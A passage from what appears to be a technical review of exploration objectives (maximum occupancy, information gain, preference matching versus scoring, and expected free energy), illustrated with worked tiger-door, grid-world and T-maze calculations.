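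The hard case for this account is the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed as a rival to both empowerment and active inference. On their view, agents do not explore in order to find reward. They seek food and safety so that they can go on exploring. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

with α and β as weights. The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's actions, and the second is the transition entropy. A positive β therefore rewards exactly what Furutanpey and Dustdar penalise, and an agent with β = 1 would receive 0.693 nats for every frame of the noisy screen. A negative β gives something close to empowerment. The original experiments mostly set β to 0, which leaves only the variety of actions.

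Kiefer argues that supporters of this formula rely on a constraint that the formula itself doesn't contain. Their simulations treat death as a state in which nothing varies any more, so its entropy is zero forever and the agents avoid it. Physically, he argues, death raises the total entropy of the body and its surroundings, because the body breaks down and mixes with them. An agent that maximised entropy of every kind should therefore favour death. The simulated agents avoid it only because the model already separates an agent's actions from the rest of the world, and a dead agent has no actions. Kiefer concludes that this separation works as a hidden constraint to stay alive.

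A defender could answer that the principle concerns only the variety of an agent's own actions and states, so the entropy of a decaying body is irrelevant. But a defender who says this concedes much of Kiefer's claim that someone has to specify whose variety counts. Kiefer's argument is conceptual, and he offers no new experiments. The common form also explains little about behaviour, since the light switch and the coin still appeal to different drives. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), by Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, had already derived both information gain and empowerment from a single KL divergence.

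### Is an intrinsic drive only another reward?

A sceptic may say that intrinsic motivation adds nothing to reward maximisation, because the agent still picks the action with the highest expected total reward and the designer has only changed where the reward comes from.

Whether this is right depends on which variables the reward can be a function of. In a POMDP, the reward is a function of states and actions, so its expected value is linear in the belief, but information gain is not. Suppose the expected value of some reward R(s, listen) equalled the information gain from listening at every belief. When the agent is certain that the tiger is on the left, it learns nothing by listening, so R(left, listen) must be 0. Likewise, R(right, listen) must be 0. The expected reward at a belief of 0.5 is then also 0, but the information gain there is 0.270 nats, so no reward on states and actions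 can match information gain at every belief. Letting the reward depend on the report as well doesn't help, because its expected value is still linear in the belief.

A reward defined on beliefs can match it. Araya-López and colleagues (2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP, which adds a function ρ of the belief to the ordinary reward. Cooper and Velasquez use a version in which ρ also depends on the action, and set ρ equal to the action's expected information gain. In the belief MDP this is a reward like any other and the Bellman equation still applies, so the sceptic is right about the belief MDP, though not about the POMDP.

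Information gain is an expected fall in entropy, and the tiger stays where it is, so the gains from successive listens add up to the starting entropy minus the expected final entropy. An agent that stops at a lead of 3 expects to gain 0.693 − 0.034 = 0.659 nats in total, and it cannot gain more than 0.693 however long it listens. Rewarding the agent at the end instead, according to how little uncertainty remains, would lead to the same policy.

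In papers from 2009 and 2010, Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues gave a reason to change an agent's reward even if the original one describes what the designer wants. They distinguished the reward the agent works for from the outer goal used to measure its success, such as evolutionary fitness or a designer's objective. An agent with limited foresight or little time to learn may do better on the outer goal when it works for something else. On this view, curiosity is worth building in because it leads such an agent to do things whose benefits it cannot foresee.

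In the two-door problem, the agent that looks only two steps ahead opens a door too early, at a lead of 2, and its expected total reward is 3.99. Adding an intrinsic reward of 10 for each nat of information raises the value of listening at a lead of 2 from 6.62 to 7.22, above the 6.68 for opening, so the agent listens. At a lead of 3, listening is worth 8.46 and opening 9.40, so it opens. The agent now follows the Bayes-optimal policy, and its expected total of the original reward rises to 5.16. An agent that plans the whole episode already earns 5.16 without the bonus, so the bonus can't increase its total. The best information weight therefore depends on the agent's limitations as well as on the task. Cooper and Velasquez have tested a range of weights on several problems.

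### An agent with only curiosity

Cooper and Velasquez also removed the reward for choosing correctly and left the agent with information gain. In 5,000 episodes of the two-door problem, this agent never listened. It opened the safe door 50.1% of the time, which is chance, and its average reward was −44.93.

The agent meant to seek only information gathers none, probably because it still counts the 1 unit it loses each time it listens. The problem contains only 0.693 nats of uncertainty, so the information gained by listening can never offset the loss from even one listen. Opening either door has a value of 0 to this agent, so it opens one at once.

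The same kind of agent failed in the opposite way on Tileworld, where a target is hidden in one of 36 cells and the agent can scan the grid before choosing a cell. It scanned 200 times in every episode, never found the target and scored −200. Each scan yields at most 0.193 nats and reduces reward by 1, so an agent that counted this penalty would not have scanned at all. The two results are consistent only if the agent ignored the penalty in Tileworld, though Cooper and Velasquez do not discuss the difference. If it had also ignored the penalty in the two-door task, it would never have opened a door, because it would always have expected a little more information from listening again.

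## Preferences as a distribution: scoring outcomes or matching them

An agent that listens loses some reward and gains some information, and comparing the two requires a common unit. Several objectives provide one by expressing the reward as a probability distribution over outcomes, so that both can be measured in nats.

The result is a preference distribution, written p̃(o), which gives more probability to the outcomes an agent prefers. The usual recipe is

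p̃(o) = exp(r(o) ÷ τ) ÷ Z

Here r(o) is the reward for outcome o, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. Z is the sum of exp(r(o) ÷ τ) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log p̃(o) = r(o) ÷ τ − log Z

Since Z is the same for every outcome, an agent that maximises the average of log p̃(o) makes the same choices as one that maximises average reward.

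The distribution does add a scale, because doubling every reward changes the preference distribution but leaves a reward maximiser's choices unchanged. At the two doors, the prize is worth 110 more than the tiger. If those are the only outcomes and the temperature is 50, the preference distribution gives the prize 0.9 and the tiger 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the tiger's share falls to 0.000017. The temperature τ sets the scale by making one nat equivalent to τ units of reward.

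The distribution can also specify how often each outcome should occur. Rewards of 10 and −100 rank the prize above the tiger and set the gap between them. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 can also be read as a target, with the prize in nine episodes out of ten and the tiger in one. A designer who chose those rewards almost certainly did not want that. Whether the agent pursues this target depends on whether it uses the distribution to score outcomes or tries to match it.

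### Two goals that differ by an entropy

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, separate two goals that an agent could have. It can choose actions a that maximise its expected log preference, which they call the evidence objective:

expected log preference = Σ p(o | a) log p̃(o)

Or it can choose actions that minimise its outcome divergence, which they call the divergence objective:

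outcome divergence = D(p(o | a) ‖ p̃(o)) = Σ p(o | a) log [p(o | a) ÷ p̃(o)]

In both objectives, p(o | a) is the agent's prediction of what will happen. An agent with the evidence objective (a "scoring agent") scores each outcome and seeks the highest average score. An agent with the divergence objective (a "matching agent") tries to make its predictions match the whole preference distribution.

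Splitting the logarithm in the divergence shows how the goals are related:

outcome divergence = −H(O) − expected log preference

H(O) is the entropy of the predicted outcomes. A matching agent's objective therefore increases with both the average score and the variety of its outcomes. In units of reward, it maximises expected reward plus τ × H(O). As the temperature τ falls towards zero, matching becomes equivalent to maximising expected reward, except that a matching agent still breaks ties in favour of variety.

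Millidge and colleagues write the formula for p̃ with exp(−r), which would make the most rewarding outcome the least preferred. They describe the reverse in the text, so the term should be exp(r). The same error appears in Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), which develops the same distinction.

They illustrate the two objectives with a preferred distribution that has two humps, centred on 1 and 4. They optimise a predicted distribution, also with two humps, for each objective. Under the evidence objective, it narrowed to a sharp spike at the preferred distribution's peak. Under the divergence objective, it matched the preferred distribution almost exactly.

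### Preferences of nine to one

To see the difference, suppose there are two outcomes, a favourite with preference 0.9 and an alternative with preference 0.1. The agent can bring about either one at will or choose between them at random.

| Chance of the favourite | Expected log preference | Entropy | Outcome divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

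Suppose the preferred distribution gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A scoring agent always takes the favourite, because any chance of the alternative lowers its average score. A matching agent that can randomise takes the favourite nine times out of ten, because taking it every time leaves a divergence of 0.105 nats. However, the paper's formulas rank fixed sequences of actions. Among actions with certain results, the favourite also has the lowest divergence, so a matching agent limited to those actions would choose it every time.

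If the preferences at the two doors are set with a temperature of 50, a matching agent that knew where the tiger was would still open the tiger's door in one episode out of ten, and its average reward would be −1 instead of 10. At a temperature of 10, matching would lower the average by only 0.002.

People often behave in a similar way, which psychologists call probability matching. If one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, many people choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They are then rewarded on 82% of trials, compared with 90% if they always chose the better option. Millidge and colleagues suggest that such people are minimising a divergence, and that the habit may help them when conditions change or there are hidden patterns to learn.

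The fit is weaker than it looks, because the 90% and 10% in these experiments are payoff rates, not preferences. Suppose the outcome is whether the person is paid, and their preference for being paid is 0.9. Always choosing the better option matches that preference exactly. The preference would have to be 0.82 to produce a nine-to-one mix of choices, and 0.58 to produce a seven-to-three mix between options that pay 70% and 30% of the time. No single preference for being paid gives matching in both tasks. The explanation works if people prefer the options themselves in proportion to how often each pays, but that comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain.

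### Scoring as a short description

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the scoring agent's goal from coding theory. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes that are more probable under a model. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so if an agent's preference distribution assigns 0.9 to one outcome and 0.1 to another, the first takes 0.15 bits and the second 3.32. An agent that acts to minimise the expected description length of the world, in a code built for its preference distribution, therefore maximises expected log preference.

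Conversely, the exponential recipe turns any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a code, with a different code for each temperature. For someone building a house, the matching model gives a finished house high probability. Under that model, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building shortens the description.

In coding terms, the average description length is the entropy of what happens plus its divergence from the preference distribution. If the agent cannot change the entropy, scoring and matching favour the same choice. johnswentworth adds that where the agent can change it, one can redescribe the problem so that the entropy is fixed. Suppose an agent either takes the favourite or decides by flipping a fair coin. If the coin is flipped in both cases, and its result counts as part of the outcome with no preference between heads and tails,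 both choices have the same outcome entropy. The outcome divergence is then 0.105 nats for taking the favourite and 1.204 for deciding by coin flip, which are the scoring agent's figures from the table with the sign reversed.

A matching agent's preference for variety thus depends on what the designer counts as an outcome. If the outcome includes the coin flip, the agent gains nothing by letting the coin decide. A scoring agent ranks the two choices the same way whether or not the coin flip is included.

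One commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked what happens when utility has no upper limit, as for an agent that always wants more paperclips. The exponentials then sum to infinity, so no constant Z can turn them into probabilities. johnswentworth replied that one can leave the distribution unnormalised and compare outcomes by the difference in their description lengths. That preserves the scores, but the numbers can no longer serve as target frequencies. Another commenter, localdeity, imagined an agent that likes three quarters of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, scattered at random. Confining the world to those states reduces the number of bits needed to specify a state only from 100 to 99.58. This is a fair complaint about the title, which suggests that pursuing a goal always compresses the world noticeably, but it doesn't affect the algebra.

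### From matching to curiosity

Millidge and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from the entropy term, namely that it explains where information seeking comes from. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent that minimises outcome divergence raises the entropy of its predicted outcomes, as far as its preferences allow.
2. When hidden states produce the outcomes, that entropy includes the agent's information gain about those states, so a matching agent seeks information.
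3. Expected log preference equals minus outcome divergence minus outcome entropy. An agent that maximises it therefore lowers the entropy, and the information gain along with it.
4. An objective that is to produce information seeking must therefore be a divergence objective.

The claim that entropy includes information gain is true but incomplete. Entropy also includes ambiguity, the noise that knowing the hidden state would not remove:

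H(O) = information gain + ambiguity

(The paper's version is missing a minus sign on the left, so it makes entropy negative as printed.) The matching agent is rewarded for the total, so a nat of noise counts exactly as much as a nat of information.

To see the consequence, suppose the agent listens for the tiger and the outcome is the report, "left" or "right". The agent has no preference, so each report has preference 0.5. We can compare the agent's hearing, which is right 85% of the time, with a perfect sensor and with the toss of a coin marked "left" and "right".

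| Source of the report | Information gain | Ambiguity | Entropy | Outcome divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Hearing, first listen | 0.270 | 0.423 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Hearing, second listen | 0.145 | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.125 |

At first, the matching agent is indifferent between a perfect sensor, a fairly good one and a coin toss. After listening once, it prefers the coin toss to listening again, because it can partly predict the next report and so the reports vary less. Listening again would still give it information about the tiger. The noisy television of the previous section is a worse case. With no preference among frames, a 64-pixel screen of pure noise has a divergence of zero, while a screen that never changes has a divergence of 44 nats.

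Millidge and colleagues note that a matching agent also maximises the noise term. In his thesis, Millidge discusses a related objective that matches states as well as observations, and describes the extra term as a source of random exploration. This description is accurate, but it weakens the claim that the objective produces directed exploration, because the agent cannot distinguish random exploration from informative exploration.

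The paper has another way of writing outcome divergence that displays information gain by itself:

outcome divergence = E[D(p(o | s) ‖ p̃(o))] − information gain

The preference term, on the left of the minus sign, and the information gain are not independent, so the information gain is not simply a bonus added to a preference score. Both terms are 0.270 for the first listen and zero for the coin. A better sensor increases both by the same amount, because sharper observations are further from an even preference.

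If the options are equally noisy, the one with the highest entropy is also the most informative, and a matching agent with no preference among the observations will choose it. This includes worlds without noise, where the agent could remove all uncertainty. In general, telling the sensor from the coin requires a formula that penalises ambiguity, as expected free energy does.

### Does a reward maximiser avoid information?

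The claim about reward maximisers rests on a rewriting:

expected log preference = −outcome divergence − H(O)

The equation is correct, but its apparent penalty on entropy cancels out, because outcome divergence itself contains −H(O). Adding and subtracting any other quantity would produce a similar apparent penalty. Take three sources of reports: the agent's hearing, a fair coin and a recording that always plays "left". With even preferences, the recording has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.693 nats, while the other two have an entropy of 0.693 and a divergence of 0. The expected log preference is −0.693 for all three. A scoring agent therefore will not give up anything either to avoid information or to get information it cannot use.

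The conclusion can reverse once the agent can use what it learns. Suppose listening is free, the temperature is 50, and only what is behind the opened door counts as the outcome. The agent again listens until it reaches a given lead.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Chance of the prize | Expected log preference | Outcome divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.204 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 85% | −0.435 | 0.012 |
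| 2 | 97.0% | −0.172 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 99.5% | −0.117 | 0.083 |

The scoring agent, which maximises reward, gains from every further report. Its first listen is worth 0.77 nats, which is the 38.5 units of reward found earlier divided by the temperature. The matching agent, which minimises divergence, does best among these rules by stopping at a lead of 1, because a higher lead would bring it the prize more often than it prefers. It would keep listening only if it could use what it learned to occasionally meet the tiger on purpose.

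Part of the disagreement comes from how the paper sets up the choice. Its formulas select an open-loop plan, and an agent following such a plan has no reward-based reason to listen. This is because the plan is open-loop, not because of the evidence objective.

Millidge and colleagues come close to granting this. They say in their introduction that an agent seeking the most total reward must explore until its estimates are reliable and then exploit them, which amounts to recognising the value of information. They also accept that matching does slightly worse than maximising utility in tasks that need no exploration. They predict that matching will do better in changing environments, but they are comparing it with an agent they describe as greedy. The Bayes-optimal agent is not greedy in this sense, and if its model is right, no matching agent can have a higher expected reward. The paper is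 mainly theoretical and doesn't compare the two kinds of agent on a task. They call for experiments on whether people or other agents follow either objective.

### Writing preferences down in practice

Researchers still have to choose the preferred distribution. In small environments, they write the probabilities by hand. In larger applications, they often take an existing task, treat its reward signal as something the agent observes, and give high rewards a high preferred probability.

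Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of specifying an agent's preferences by hand. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3-by-3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. Each agent could see where it was but had to learn what its moves did. Some had a hard goal, with nearly all the preference on one cell. Others had a soft goal, with more preference for cells nearer the target. Half the agents also had goal shaping, a separate preference distribution for each time step that gave them intermediate goals to follow. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. Each episode had five time steps, including the start, and only 6 of the 256 possible four-move plans led to the target.

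| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | A smaller drop, but slightly fewer successes overall |

Torresan and colleagues report that the unshaped agents reached the target 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard ones. These are probably percentages of all steps. An agent can be on the target only at the last of the five steps, so the figures would mean success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference is too small to show that either kind of goal works better.

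The shaped agents succeeded but learned less about the grid because they kept to one route. The unshaped agents found all six routes, which might help them if one were blocked, though the study did not test this.

The unshaped agents also showed that matching can favour a plan whose results are unknown. Their objective was expected free energy, in which outcome divergence, here measured over cells, was the largest term. It gave some failing plans a better score than plans that reached the target. A made-up preference distribution, with 0.9 on the target and 0.0125 on each of the other eight cells, shows how this can happen. An agent that knows a good route is certain that it will spend three steps on other cells, at 4.38 nats each, and then arrive, for a total divergence of 13.3 nats. If it has no idea where an untried plan leads, it may predict all nine cells with equal probability at each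 step. The divergence is then 1.71 nats a step, or 6.8 over four steps, so the untried plan scores better. Expected log preference would reverse the ranking, with −13.3 for the known route and −15.6 for the untried plan.

Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit epistemic drive, since it pushes agents towards plans they have rarely tried. It worked as curiosity here because moves in the grid always have the same effect, so an agent that tries a plan removes its uncertainty about it. If the same move could end in different cells, a plan would keep some of its advantage however often the agent tried it. Even in the grid, the agents succeeded partly because of how they chose their moves. They added up the probability of each move across all plans and took the most probable move, rather than following the single most probable plan. This move was usually a step towards the target.

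The experiment is small, and its preferences concern only the agent's position, but it supports the researchers' view that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A soft goal corresponds to a reward the agent receives nearly everywhere, a hard goal to one it receives only at the end, and goal shaping to the intermediate rewards that reinforcement learning has long used. A designer who uses outcome divergence also has to choose the right temperature, because it determines how much reward the agent gives up for variety.

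## Expected free energy: one formula for preference and information

An agent that minimises outcome divergence alone cannot distinguish an accurate sensor from a coin toss. An agent that scores outcomes can, but only if it has a use for the sensor's readings. Active inference agents plan by minimising expected free energy, which favours the sensor whether or not the agent can use its readings. Expected free energy is commonly written either as a preference score combined with information gain or as an outcome divergence combined with a penalty for noise. The two forms are equal under the usual assumptions.

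### The definition and its two readings

Let π be an open-loop plan. For each plan, the agent predicts a distribution over hidden states, Q(s | π). Its model of how states produce observations, P(o | s), then gives the observations it should expect. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, define the expected free energy of the plan as

G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log p̃(o, s)]

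The expectation is taken over Q, the agent's forecast of the pairs of states and observations under the plan. The second distribution, p̃(o, s), is the target, a preference-biased model that gives more probability to the states and observations the agent prefers. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues keep the two strictly apart because some earlier papers used one symbol, P(o), for both the model's predictions and the agent's preferences.

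Preferences over observations fix only part of the biased model, namely p̃(o). The designer still has to say which states lie behind each observation, p̃(s | o). The usual assumption is that this equals the agent's own exact posterior, Q(s | o, π), which is the belief it would hold after following the plan and observing o. The first reading then takes four lines:

G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log p̃(o) − log p̃(s | o)]

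= E[log Q(s | π) − log p̃(o) − log Q(s | o, π)]

= −E[log p̃(o)] − E[log Q(s | o, π) − log Q(s | π)]

= −expected log preference − information gain

The first line splits the biased model by the product rule, the second applies the assumption, and the third regroups the terms. The last expectation in the third line is the information gain.

For the second reading, Bayes' rule gives

Q(s | π) ÷ Q(s | o, π) = Q(o | π) ÷ P(o | s)

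Replacing the ratio on the left with the one on the right turns beliefs about states into predictions about observations:

G(π) = E[log Q(o | π) − log P(o | s) − log p̃(o)]

= E[log Q(o | π) − log p̃(o)] + E[−log P(o | s)]

= outcome divergence + ambiguity

As before, ambiguity is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the state.

If p̃(s | o) differs from the agent's posterior, G(π) contains an extra term, the expected KL divergence between the two. This term is never negative, so the sum of the other two terms, negative expected log preference and negative information gain, is only a lower bound on G(π).

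### The two doors, computed both ways

To apply the formula to the tiger problem, we set the temperature to 1, so that log preference equals reward minus a constant and one nat is worth one unit of reward. This choice of scale doesn't affect the algebra, but it matters a great deal otherwise. The constant is about 10, because the prize dominates the sum that normalises the preferences. The table omits the constant because it is the same for every action. Consulting any source of reports reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, and an agent that opens a door sees what is behind it.

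| Action | Expected log preference | Information gain | Outcome divergence | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | −1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 |
| Hearing, first listen | −1 | 0.270 | 0.307 | 0.423 | 0.730 |
| Hearing, second listen | −1 | 0.145 | 0.432 | 0.423 | 0.855 |
| Fair coin | −1 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Recording that always plays "left" | −1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
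| Opening a door at once | −45 | 0.693 | 44.307 | 0 | 44.307 |

For the first listen, the first reading gives 1 − 0.270 and the second gives 0.307 + 0.423, both of which equal 0.730. Opening a door at once scores 45 − 0.693 = 44.307. This would tell the agent where the tiger is, but the 0.693 nats gained would offset little of the expected loss of 45.

The perfect sensor, the first listen and the coin have the same outcome divergence and differ only in ambiguity. Including ambiguity also reverses the matching agent's odd preference, after one report, for a coin toss over a second listen. The coin has the lower divergence (0.307 against 0.432), but adding ambiguity brings it to 1.000 and the listen to 0.855.

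Low ambiguity does not by itself make an observation informative. Da Costa and colleagues describe minimising ambiguity as choosing states that produce unambiguous and informative outcomes, such as switching on a light in the dark. The recording is perfectly unambiguous because the agent always knows what it will hear, but the agent learns nothing from it. It scores poorly because it never varies, which makes the outcome divergence high. The coin has high ambiguity and low divergence, which add up to the same total, so an agent that minimises expected free energy is indifferent between pure noise and pure repetition as long as it has no preference among the outcomes.

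### Counting the entropy once

Two identities from earlier sections explain why the readings agree:

expected log preference = −outcome divergence − H(O)

information gain = H(O) − ambiguity

Adding the two cancels the outcome entropy H(O). Outcome divergence already includes a reward for H(O), which contains the information gain. The ambiguity term then subtracts the part of H(O) that is only noise.

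A designer who wants an agent both to match its preferences and to seek information might therefore make a mistake by minimising outcome divergence minus information gain. That objective counts the outcome entropy twice:

outcome divergence − information gain = −expected log preference − 2H(O) + ambiguity

It gives 0.307 for the coin and 1.000 for the recording. Although neither carries any information, the agent would give up to 0.693 units of reward to hear the coin instead of the recording. Information gain should be combined with expected log preference, and outcome divergence with ambiguity.

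### Preferences over states

A designer may instead put preferences on hidden states, such as where a robot is, rather than on what its camera shows. The biased model then combines state preferences with the agent's ordinary model of its sensors, p̃(o, s) = P(o | s) p̃(s), and the definition becomes

G(π) = D(Q(s | π) ‖ p̃(s)) + ambiguity

The first term is a state divergence, measured from predicted states to preferred ones. Champion and colleagues examined whether this version, the two readings above and a fourth formula all follow from a single definition. They found that

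−expected log preference − information gain = outcome divergence + ambiguity

≤ state divergence + ambiguity = −H(S) − E[log p̃(o, s)]

where H(S) is the entropy of the predicted states. The formulas thus form two pairs. Members of a pair are exactly equal, but the second pair is only an upper bound on the first. The gap closes when each state always produces its own distinct observation, because states and observations then carry the same information.

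The comparison also requires both sets of preferences to come from the same biased model, which limits what an agent can prefer to observe. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its usual observation with probability 0.6. If a designer wants preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 over the observations, the matching preferences over states would have to be 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. Likewise, an agent hears "left" only 85% of the time when the tiger is on the left, so no preference over the tiger's position can produce a preference of 0.9 for hearing "left".

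The designer also can't avoid the problem by assuming that the biased model shares both the agent's sensor model and its posterior. Champion and colleagues prove that the preferred states would then have to equal the states the agent already expects, so the designer could not choose preferences independently.

The state version can also remove the drive for information. Suppose the agent can go either to a perfect sensor or to a quiet corner where it hears nothing, and it prefers all four combinations of place and tiger position equally. Neither place has any ambiguity. At a belief of 0.5, the state divergence is 0.693 nats for both, so the agent is indifferent between learning where the tiger is and learning nothing. If it instead had equal preferences over the observations "left", "right" and silence, it would favour the sensor by 0.693 nats. The equal state preferences imply a preference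 of 0.5 for silence and 0.25 for each report, and this stronger preference for silence exactly offsets the sensor's information gain.

The plan with the lowest upper bound may not have the lowest expected free energy, although Champion and colleagues remark that minimising the bound will also minimise the expected free energy. At a belief of 0.85, the state version still gives both places 0.964. The outcome version, with preferences derived from the same biased model, gives 0.964 for the sensor and 0.693 for the quiet corner.

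Champion and colleagues acknowledge that both versions still give usable planners, but they warn against switching freely between them. Preferences over states are always valid, but they are hard to write down when a neural network has learned its own representation of the state. Champion and colleagues add that only the state version has a published justification from a more basic assumption, though attempts to derive the formula are themselves disputed.

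### When the rules are unknown

If the agent is also unsure of the rules, the biased model covers them too, and parameter information gain joins the formula. With preferences over observations and exact posteriors,

G(π) = −expected log preference − state information gain − parameter information gain

The last term, novelty, compares the agent's beliefs about the rules before and after it learns which state went with which observation.

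The earlier agent, which gives equal odds to good hearing (85%) and useless hearing (50%), has an average accuracy of 67.5%, so its first listen gives only 0.063 nats of information about the tiger. The novelty term adds 0.073 nats, even though the first report alone doesn't change the agent's odds on its hearing. The formula includes this term because the agent could later check the report against the tiger's actual position. The two terms add up to the information that the report carries about the tiger and the hearing jointly, and the expected free energy of the listen is 0.865.

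Da Costa and colleagues give an approximation that a program can compute from counts. The agent records how often each observation has occurred in each state, beginning with some imaginary counts that represent its initial uncertainty. If the counts for a state total a₀ and there are n possible observations, averaging their approximation over those observations gives

novelty ≈ (n − 1) ÷ 2a₀

For the noisy screen, if the agent starts with one white and one black imaginary frame, the approximation gives 0.25 nats for the first real frame, while the exact value is 0.193. After 100 frames, both are about 0.005.

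When the rules are unknown, novelty can also be counted twice. The ambiguity of the first listen is 0.631 nats if the agent calculates it from its average accuracy, and 0.558 nats if it calculates the ambiguity for each kind of hearing and then averages. The difference, 0.073 nats, is the novelty. A formula can subtract novelty from the larger figure or use the smaller figure, which already accounts for it. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) uses the smaller figure in the planning objective and subtracts novelty as well. Waldeck argues that this is not a double count, because two separate parts of the objective contribute one unit each. But it gives learning about observations twice the weight it has in the formula of Da Costa and colleagues.

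The same paper includes a test of what happens without novelty. An agent in a small grid maze had to reach a goal without knowing what it would observe in each cell. A short route ran through fog, where the agent could lose track of its position, and a longer route was clear. Each planner had 100 episodes, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Planner | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|
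| Full objective | 95.8 |
| Goal preference only | 81.4 |
| Full objective without either novelty term | 0 |
| Random moves | 1.0 |

Without the novelty term, the agent bumped into the wall beside its starting cell in every episode. It knew nothing about the other cells, so each seemed as noisy as possible, with an ambiguity of about 3.2 nats per step, while the goal was worth only 4. When the ambiguity penalty is computed from average beliefs, ignorance raises it just as noise does, so the agent needs the novelty term to distinguish the two.

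In a second maze, the agent had to learn what its moves did. Removing the novelty term for those moves made no difference, because another part of Waldeck's planner also favoured uncertain moves. Waldeck designed both mazes so that the agent could survive exploring and so that knowing the rules changed the best route, and says that the advantage depends on such conditions.

### From scores to choices

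Active inference agents usually turn their scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

Q(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) ÷ Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

The sum runs over all the plans the agent is considering. The number γ, called the precision, determines how strongly the agent favours the best plan. If the agent is choosing among a first listen, a coin toss and opening a door, then with γ = 1 the probabilities are 0.57 for listening, 0.43 for the coin and almost zero for the door. With γ = 10, the probability of listening rises to 0.94. Raising the precision doesn't change the ranking of the plans, but raising the information weight can.

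*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that samples a plan from these probabilities and takes that plan's next action. At γ = 1, such an agent would toss the uninformative coin nearly half the time. Da Costa and colleagues' agent instead adds up the probabilities of all plans that share the same next action and takes the action with the highest total.

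For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the expected free energy of each step. The usual method predicts each step without accounting for what the agent will have observed by then. In the plan "listen, then listen again", it therefore counts 0.270 nats for each listen, although the second would bring only 0.145, and the plan scores 1.459 instead of 1.585. The agent corrects part of this error by planning again after every real observation. A recursive version of the formula avoids it by updating the belief after each imagined observation.

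### Dropping terms from the formula

Several older objectives are parts of expected free energy, and Friston and colleagues list them by the term that is missing.

Without preferences, every outcome is equally good and only information gain remains, which is Lindley's criterion for choosing experiments. An agent that followed this criterion at the two doors would open one immediately, regardless of the risk of finding the tiger, because opening a door gives 0.693 nats of information and listening gives 0.270.

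Without information gain, the objective is expected utility. The agent still prefers any source of reports to opening a door at once (1 against 45), but it is indifferent among the perfect sensor, its own hearing, the coin and the recording.

Removing ambiguity from expected free energy leaves a divergence from preferred outcomes or states. Engineers call this KL control, and economists relate it to risk-sensitive choice. Da Costa and colleagues note that ambiguity doesn't affect decisions if it is the same for every plan. In that case, an agent that follows KL control also minimises expected free energy. If we also remove preferences, the agent seeks the greatest variety of outcomes.

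Sajid and colleagues summarise the first two cases as showing that active inference is Bayesian decision theory plus optimal Bayesian design. They also conclude that maximising expected utility is optimal only when there is no information to gain or no remaining uncertainty. The algebra does not support that conclusion, because it shows only that expected utility is one part of a larger formula, not that an agent needs the rest. The Bayes-optimal agent at the two doors, for example, has no information term and still listens about four times.

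### A mouse in a T-shaped maze

To show what each part does, Sajid and colleagues simulated three agents in the same T-shaped maze. Each agent is a mouse that starts at the centre. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse makes two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. The log preference is 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for everything else. The outcome in each arm matches the cheese's assigned location with probability 0.98.

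These numbers are enough to score the first move, leaving out the constant:

| First move | Expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Enter the left or right arm | 0 | 0.595 | −0.595 |

The gains and losses in the arms cancel, so the first move depends only on information. The cue is slightly better than the arms because it is fully reliable and they are not. Once the mouse has seen the cue, the correct arm has an expected log preference of 5.76, which makes it by far the best second move.

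In the formula's sense, the centre has no ambiguity, because the mouse always observes the same thing there. Like the recording, the centre is predictable and uninformative. Sajid and colleagues call it ambiguous in a different sense, meaning that the mouse cannot tell from there where the cheese is.

Each agent played 50 trials. The cheese changed sides on trials 10 to 12 and again on trial 30, but the agents could not carry anything they learned from one trial to the next.

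- The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese in every trial.
- The agent that maximised information gain went to the cue, then stayed there or returned to the centre. It had nothing left to learn, and the cheese had no value to it.
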